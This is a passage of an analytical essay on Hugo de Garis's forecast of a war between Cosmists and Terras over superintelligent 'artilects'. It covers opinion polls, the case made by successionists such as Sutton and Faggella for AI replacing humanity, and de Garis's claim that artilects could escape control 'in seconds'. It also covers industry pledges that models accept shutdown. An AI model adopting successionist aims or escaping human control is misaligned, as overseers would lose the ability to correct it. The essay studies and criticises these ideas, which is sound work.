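This objection is stronger than de Garis makes it. Voyager 1, one of the fastest spacecraft ever launched, would need more than 70,000 years to reach the distance of the nearest star. Any planet that Cosmists could reach this century would therefore be in the solar system, and artilects could travel back more easily than people travelled out, since they would not need air or food. Exile would protect the Terras only if the artilects had no interest in Earth. De Garis thinks they would probably prefer to leave for the wider cosmos,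 but if the Terras were confident of that, they would have much less reason to send anyone away.

### An even split?

De Garis had some evidence that people would divide evenly. At the end of his talks, he usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would decide to wipe humanity out. The vote typically fell between 60 to 40 in favour and 60 to 40 against. He concluded that such an even division would make the conflict more bitter.

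The nearest comparison is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The polling firm's survey was about "superhuman AI", which it defined as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| | De Garis's lecture votes | Bryson Gillette's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | People who came to hear him | 2,000 US adults, weighted to match the population |
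| What they heard or read first | His lecture | A short description that mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" |
| Choices | Yes or no | A range, from never building it to building it as quickly as possible |
| Result | 40 to 60 percent yes | 64 percent against building it under current conditions, 16 percent in favour, 16 percent ambiguous |

The 64 percent includes 30 percent who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The others would allow it once developers can show that it is safe and controllable. De Garis's question assumes that the risk exists, so most of these people would presumably have had to vote no, and his opponents would have won by about four to one. Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute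 had an interest in these results, which it published a few days before the Statement on Superintelligence, but other polls have found similar views. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI.

De Garis's audiences probably explain why he found so much more support better than his wording does, since his question is the more frightening one. In Bryson Gillette's survey, supporters of superhuman AI were 66 percent men and were more likely than average to be young and to work in technology. Among people who work on AI or machine learning, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, which is very close to his lecture results. Heavily regulated development was even more popular with them, so some must have supported both. If his audiences were mostly technical, he may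 have measured opinion in his own profession.

Opinion may also have changed since de Garis held the votes. Zhang (2019) found only "mixed support" among Americans for developing high-level machine intelligence, although they already expected it to do more harm than good. An AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that by October 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted it under human control.

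These majorities have not yet formed a Terra movement. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. Neither major party has taken up the cause. YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans think AI is advancing too quickly, and the AP-NORC poll found little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI.

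The nearest thing to a mass vote against AI was in November 2026, when Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centers. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. But Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reported that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. They objected mainly to having the buildings nearby, whereas a Terra would object to what the computers might become. Still, enough local victories could slow AI development whatever the voters' reasons.

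### People who welcome successors

A few people hold views close to the Cosmists'. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. The first is also de Garis's starting point. Sutton thinks people should regard the change as a success and be proud of it, as parents are of their children.

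Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that they would be glad to let it decide the future. He also wants international coordination, because a race might produce an unworthy one. Faggella shares the Cosmists' goal but wants some of the restraint that de Garis associates with the Terras, a combination de Garis did not foresee.

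*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says such ideas are gradually gaining momentum and that some of their advocates explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction. It also mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion around a "Godhead" based on AI. De Garis expected this kind of religious feeling, though the church never became a mass movement.

It is hard to tell how many people agree with Sutton or Faggella, because none of the polls above included a question on whether AI should replace humanity. The closest result is that 23 percent of Bryson Gillette's respondents called potential human extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Many of them probably thought extinction too unlikely to count, and others may have misread a question with so many negatives. Support for fast development is also a poor measure, since people can want powerful AI for medicine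 or profit and still expect to remain in charge of it.

### Builders who promise to keep control

Most of the companies building advanced AI say they will keep it under control, which is neither the Cosmist nor the Terra position. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. As THE Journal reported, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. The American and Chinese governments take a similar position, and roughly eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control. If people can control very capable machines, Cosmists and Terras have much less to fight about.

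De Garis would probably reply that obedient machines are a different subject, which his essay set aside as "not the issue being discussed". He worried about a machine that redesigns itself, which he thought could not stay obedient for long. In his view, companies that promise control will eventually have to choose between stopping development and giving up control, and the two factions will form then.

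The reply is convincing only if control fails as machines become more capable, which is still an open question. But it does raise the question of what any company that promises control would do if it could make a model more capable only by giving up the ability to shut it down. Microsoft's draft implies that the company would stop, which is the Terra answer, although Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train a model. A competitor might answer differently, or might loosen its controls so gradually that it never noticed it had a choice.

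## How de Garis changed the forecast and how others received it

In 1989 de Garis predicted a war over artilects, but he did not say when it would start or how many people would die. Over the next two decades he added both predictions and a third faction, and changed "Terras" to "Terrans". The main later versions of the forecast are a 1997 interview with Wired, the article *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), the book *The Artilect War*, which he had drafted by 2001 and published in 2005, and the 2008 conference paper.

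| | 1989 essay | 2001 article and book draft | 2008 conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Decision on artilects between 2009 and 2039, no date for the war | War in the second half of the century, probably late | War late in the century |
| Deaths | No figure | Billions | Billions |
| Factions | Cosmists and Terras | Cosmists and Terrans, with Cyborgs as a third category or a subgroup of the Cosmists | Cosmists, Terrans and "arguably" Cyborgs |
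| De Garis's own side | Undeclared | Both, but a Cosmist at heart | "Highly ambivalent" |

### Bigger machines and a war in space

The essay presented moving the Cosmists to a distant planet as a possible way to avoid the war, but by August 1997 de Garis was forecasting that their move into space would start it. The cryptographer Hal Finney summarised the Wired interview in a mailing-list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997). According to his summary, the Cosmists would take refuge in space to build their artilects, the Terrans would pursue them "with intent to destroy", and the Cosmists would have to develop weapons as quickly as they could. Finney contrasted this with Moravec's view that AIs in space would leave Earth alone for some time while their skills matured.

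De Garis's change of forecast follows from the essay's objection to exile, which is that the artilects could come back. Terrans who believed this would want to attack before the Cosmists finished building them, and the Cosmists' departure would be a clear sign that the work had started.

The machines also became much more powerful. In the essay, artilects surpass people as much as people surpass mice. In the 2001 draft, de Garis compares an artilect talking to a human with a human talking to a rock. He gives the calculation behind this in the conference paper. A brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with $10^4$ connections each, and each connection signals at up to 10 bits per second, so

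$$10^{11}\times10^{4}\times10 = 10^{16}\ \text{bits per second}.$$

A handheld object contains roughly $10^{24}$ atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could switch in a millionth of a billionth of a second, the object would process about $10^{39}$ bits per second, which de Garis rounds up to $10^{40}$. That is a trillion trillion times the figure for the brain. An artilect the size of an asteroid would be even faster.

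He expected memory to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, but today's chips still use far more than one atom per bit. De Garis also admits that the calculation measures switching, not intelligence. This matters for the Cosmists' argument too, because he writes in the 2001 article that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, a number that seems to come from the same kind of calculation. He gives no reason to think that a being's moral value increases with the number of bits it can switch.

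### De Garis takes both sides

In 2001, de Garis wrote that he was both a Cosmist and a Terran. He thought human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than never seeing artilects built, and he conceded that this "sounds monstrous". According to the book draft, he had presented both cases neutrally for about ten years, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking everyone else to choose. He then privately sided with the Cosmists but continued to warn the public as a Terran would.

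De Garis defends his choice with a story in which an alien visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything with more than one cell. There will be no animals, no people and no Beethoven's Ninth. If that would be a tragedy, he argues, preventing artilects might be one too, even though people are too limited to know what they would be missing.

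The story is persuasive partly because everyone who hears it has benefited from what happened to the bacteria. It shows that replacing one form of life with another can produce something valuable, but not that artilects would do so. Unlike the bacteria, people can also understand the danger and refuse to take part.

De Garis kept trying to build artificial brains throughout this period. He told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote the profile *Hugo de Garis* in about 2001, that "real AI" was "still many decades away". He therefore thought people could benefit from robots for about 30 years and decide about artilects later. Waiting is reasonable only if the dangerous machines arrive slowly enough for people to notice and stop. In the draft, de Garis admits he could be wrong about this, because if intelligence depends on only a few discoveries about the brain, artilects could escape human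 control "in seconds".

### Why the war depends on slow progress

De Garis also expects the war only if artilects' intelligence rises slowly enough for people to divide into hostile camps. The draft's glossary defines "climbing time" as the number of years between the first signs of intelligence in artilects and the sharp rise in their intelligence. If it is less than about five years, he expects no artilect war, but he says humans might still have to fight the artilects themselves, with "zero chance of winning". He expects a climbing time of at least ten years, starting no earlier than 2030.

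This addition is the most useful one in the later versions, because it describes circumstances in which de Garis's main prediction would fail. Anyone applying it today has to decide when the climb began. If it began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the five years will end in November 2027 and the ten in November 2032. De Garis might have rejected that starting point, since he was thinking of machines modelled on the brain. He was probably right that a very fast take-off would leave little time for a war between human factions.

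In 2001 de Garis bet that the "artilect debate" would be on everyone's mind within a few years. Specialists discussed superhuman AI during the following decade, but most of the public took little notice until after ChatGPT appeared.

### The Cyborgs

Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. They already appear in the 2001 draft, although they are often described as an addition in the 2005 book. Some people had suggested to de Garis that cyborgs could prevent the war, because if everyone became an artilect, nobody would be left behind to feel threatened. De Garis calls this naive, since it would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate.

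De Garis thinks Cyborgs would make the conflict worse. By his estimate, a computer the size of a grain of sugar could have trillions of times the capacity of a human brain, so a Cyborg could look like anyone else and still be an "artilect in human disguise". Terrans would not know whom to trust. In the conference paper, he adds that the growing presence of Cyborgs would lead the Terrans to attack earlier.

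His objection to the peaceful version is good, because people who could not afford an implant, or did not want one, would still have reason to fear those who had one. But implants have developed much more slowly than AI. Today's brain implants help small numbers of patients with tasks such as controlling a computer, and nobody has used one to become more intelligent than other people. If implants continue to lag behind AI, the decision about artilects will come before any Cyborgs exist to take part in it.

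### Two routes to war

The conference paper has the clearest account of how the argument turns into a war. De Garis expects events to happen roughly in this order:

1. Robots and other brain-based products become more intelligent every year, and a debate among specialists spreads to the general public.
2. Political parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions.
3. People begin to assassinate the heads of brain-building companies, and to burn and sabotage robot factories.
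4. The Terrans seize a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million.
5. The Cosmists, who have prepared for this, strike back, and billions of people die.

The first step has largely happened, although chatbots rather than household robots caused the alarm. The second has not, since no major party has formed around the question.

The third step would be weaker evidence for the forecast than it seems. People have attacked the owners and builders of new technology before without starting a war. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed machines that threatened their livelihoods, began wrecking machinery in 1811 and murdered a mill owner in 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers, hanged some of the leaders, and ended the movement within a few years. Ted Kaczynski, the American Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23, including a computer scientist,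 with bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against industrial technology. His campaign did not start a violent movement. Attacks on AI executives or buildings would support de Garis's sequence only if a large movement organised or defended them and governments could not contain that movement.

In the 2001 draft, de Garis describes a different route. Terran groups sabotage companies and assassinate their chiefs, but most people continue to accept intelligent machines until the machines cause a disaster. His examples are a household robot that poisons its owners, soldier robots that get out of control, and a stock market collapse that puts millions out of work. The United Nations then tries to ban machines above a certain level of intelligence. Some countries refuse because their economies depend on the industry, and the others may embargo them. He thinks every country will probably adopt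 Terran policies eventually.

The remaining Cosmists form a secret society and move several hundred people to an asteroid, posing as a mining company or perhaps a religious order. There they build artilects and develop a weapon small enough to hide, such as an artificial plague that destroys human brains. When the Terrans discover them and threaten to destroy the colony, the Cosmists reveal the weapon. Each side can then threaten the other with destruction, and the standoff lasts until war breaks out.

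This forecast differs greatly from the essay's. Although his lecture audiences split almost evenly, de Garis expects most people in this scenario to side with the Terrans. The war would then be between nearly all of humanity and a few hundred people with a terrible weapon. That would be closer to terrorism or nuclear blackmail than to a struggle between two mass movements, and an even division of opinion would matter little to it.

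His comparison of the two sides to capitalists and communists also weakens his forecast. Capitalist and communist governments had enormous arsenals and good reason to fear each other, and millions of people died in wars in countries such as Korea and Vietnam. But the United States and the Soviet Union never fought the nuclear war that would have been the equivalent of gigadeath. Cosmists and Terrans who understood how destructive a war would be would have the same reason to hold back. De Garis could answer that nuclear deterrence depends on both sides surviving if neither attacks, whereas Terrans expect to lose everything if they wait. That difference matters only to Terrans who are nearly certain that artilects would be hostile, and in his own account the Terrans argue that nobody can know.

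### Where the billions come from

De Garis uses the word "gigadeath" for the toll of a major war late in this century. In the conference paper, he reaches this estimate by plotting deaths in the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million), then extending the curve to "billions".

His arithmetic is sound. Taking 75 million for the Second World War, assuming steady exponential growth from 1815 to 1945, and continuing it for another 145 years gives a toll in 2090 of

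$$75\ \text{million}\times\left(\frac{75}{1}\right)^{145/130}\approx 9\ \text{billion}.$$

That would be most of the people on Earth. But the result depends heavily on the first point. Historians usually put deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at several million, and a figure of 4 million reduces the projection to about 2 billion. Starting instead with the Thirty Years' War, which ended in 1648 after killing perhaps 5 million people, reduces it to about 280 million. The trend is weak evidence for a forecast because it can produce either 280 million or 9 billion, depending on which war comes first.

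On the same curve, a major war in 2026 would kill about a billion people, yet no war since 1945 has come close to the death toll of either world war. De Garis could reply that he is predicting how many people would die in a major war, not how often such wars happen. If so, he is probably right that billions could die, because a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could already kill that many, mainly through famine. But he did not need the graph to reach that conclusion, since existing weapons already make it possible, and the graph cannot show that anyone will fight over artilects.

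De Garis was not very careful with the numbers either. In the 2001 article, he extrapolates from 200 million political deaths in the twentieth century, including purges and genocides as well as wars. In the conference paper, he uses 300 million. He cites no source for either figure and extrapolates to "billions" from both.

### Philosophers and the 1989 essay

The essay seems to have had little effect on the philosophers it was meant for. In 2001 de Garis was trying to persuade the ethicist Peter Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics", the new branch of moral philosophy de Garis had called for in 1989. In the conference paper, eighteen years after the essay appeared in a philosophy journal, he again asks philosophers to create the field and complains that they are "largely unaware of the issue".

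Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* has no entry for de Garis either. It covers ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk up to 1993, but lists nothing between Moravec in 1988 and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in 1993. The omission is weak evidence of how the essay was received, since Muehlhauser calls the list incomplete and includes only ideas he considers new and significant. But the essay's war between two human movements was arguably new as a serious forecast, so Muehlhauser and his assistants either did not know of it or did not think it mattered.

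### Responses to the later versions

De Garis reached a larger audience through the media than through the journal. Finney, responding to the Wired interview in 1997, was more amused than alarmed. De Garis was then working on a brain of a million artificial neurons, and Finney said he had "a ways to go before his machines take over". The comment was fair about de Garis's own project, but the forecast never required de Garis to build the machines himself.

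Chris Malcolm, in *Why robots won't rule the world* (2000), was much harsher. He collected arguments against the idea that robots or other superintelligent machines would take over from humans, and called the idea "silly". According to an encyclopedia entry, also titled *Hugo de Garis*, Malcolm described de Garis's scenario as "entertaining science fiction horror stories". Even if Malcolm was right about robots, that would not rule out the war, because people can fight over a danger they mistakenly believe exists.

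Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued in his 1997 book *March of the Machines* that machines would probably become more intelligent than people and take over. The same encyclopedia entry quotes de Garis's account of asking Warwick in 2000 which side he was on. Warwick was against building artilects, and de Garis recalled feeling "a shiver go up my spine" because the exchange reminded him of how an intellectual disagreement among Russians had ended in civil war.

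Warwick does not fit the factions very well, however. De Garis expected Terrans to hate Cyborgs as much as they hated artilects, but Warwick, the first prominent Terran he identified, was trying to become a Cyborg. Warwick had a chip implanted in his arm in 1998 and electrodes connected to a nerve in 2002, partly because he thought people might need to merge with machines to keep up with them.

Goertzel gave the most perceptive response. He admired de Garis and thought the dilemma was "real and inescapable", but he found the political predictions much less convincing than the scientific work. In *Hugo de Garis*, he doubted that there would be another world war, and suspected that any such war would be about religion, money and national pride. He expected the conflict between supporters and opponents of AI to become a huge part of public debate, but mixed up with older, more familiar disputes.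 The local votes against data centers suggest that he described the politics of AI better than de Garis did. He judged the science less well, since the brain-building machine he praised never controlled its robot kitten.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reads *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) write that authors such as Moravec and Ray Kurzweil divide the world into machine and biology, feel trapped by the limits of biological minds, and look forward to a glorious world of computation in which people escape death by uploading their minds. These authors often predict a paradise on Earth followed by the end of biological life, a two-stage history like that in Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Geraci and Robinson list de Garis's book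 in a note among the "side contributions" to this movement.

Much of this fits de Garis. He calls human lives "pathetic", describes artilects as gods, and expects robots to create great wealth for the whole planet before the war begins. But in most apocalypses, the faithful are promised salvation, and de Garis doesn't promise his Cosmists any. They remain human, and the artilects they build may kill them. Only the Cyborgs hope to become immortal, and he expects the Terrans to try to exterminate them.

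The comparison helps to explain why the later versions are much grander than the essay, and why de Garis could work towards something he thought might kill his grandchildren. It does not show that he was wrong about the danger, because a forecast can have the structure of a religious story and still be correct. Nuclear weapons, for example, are dangerous even though nuclear war resembles the Book of Revelation.
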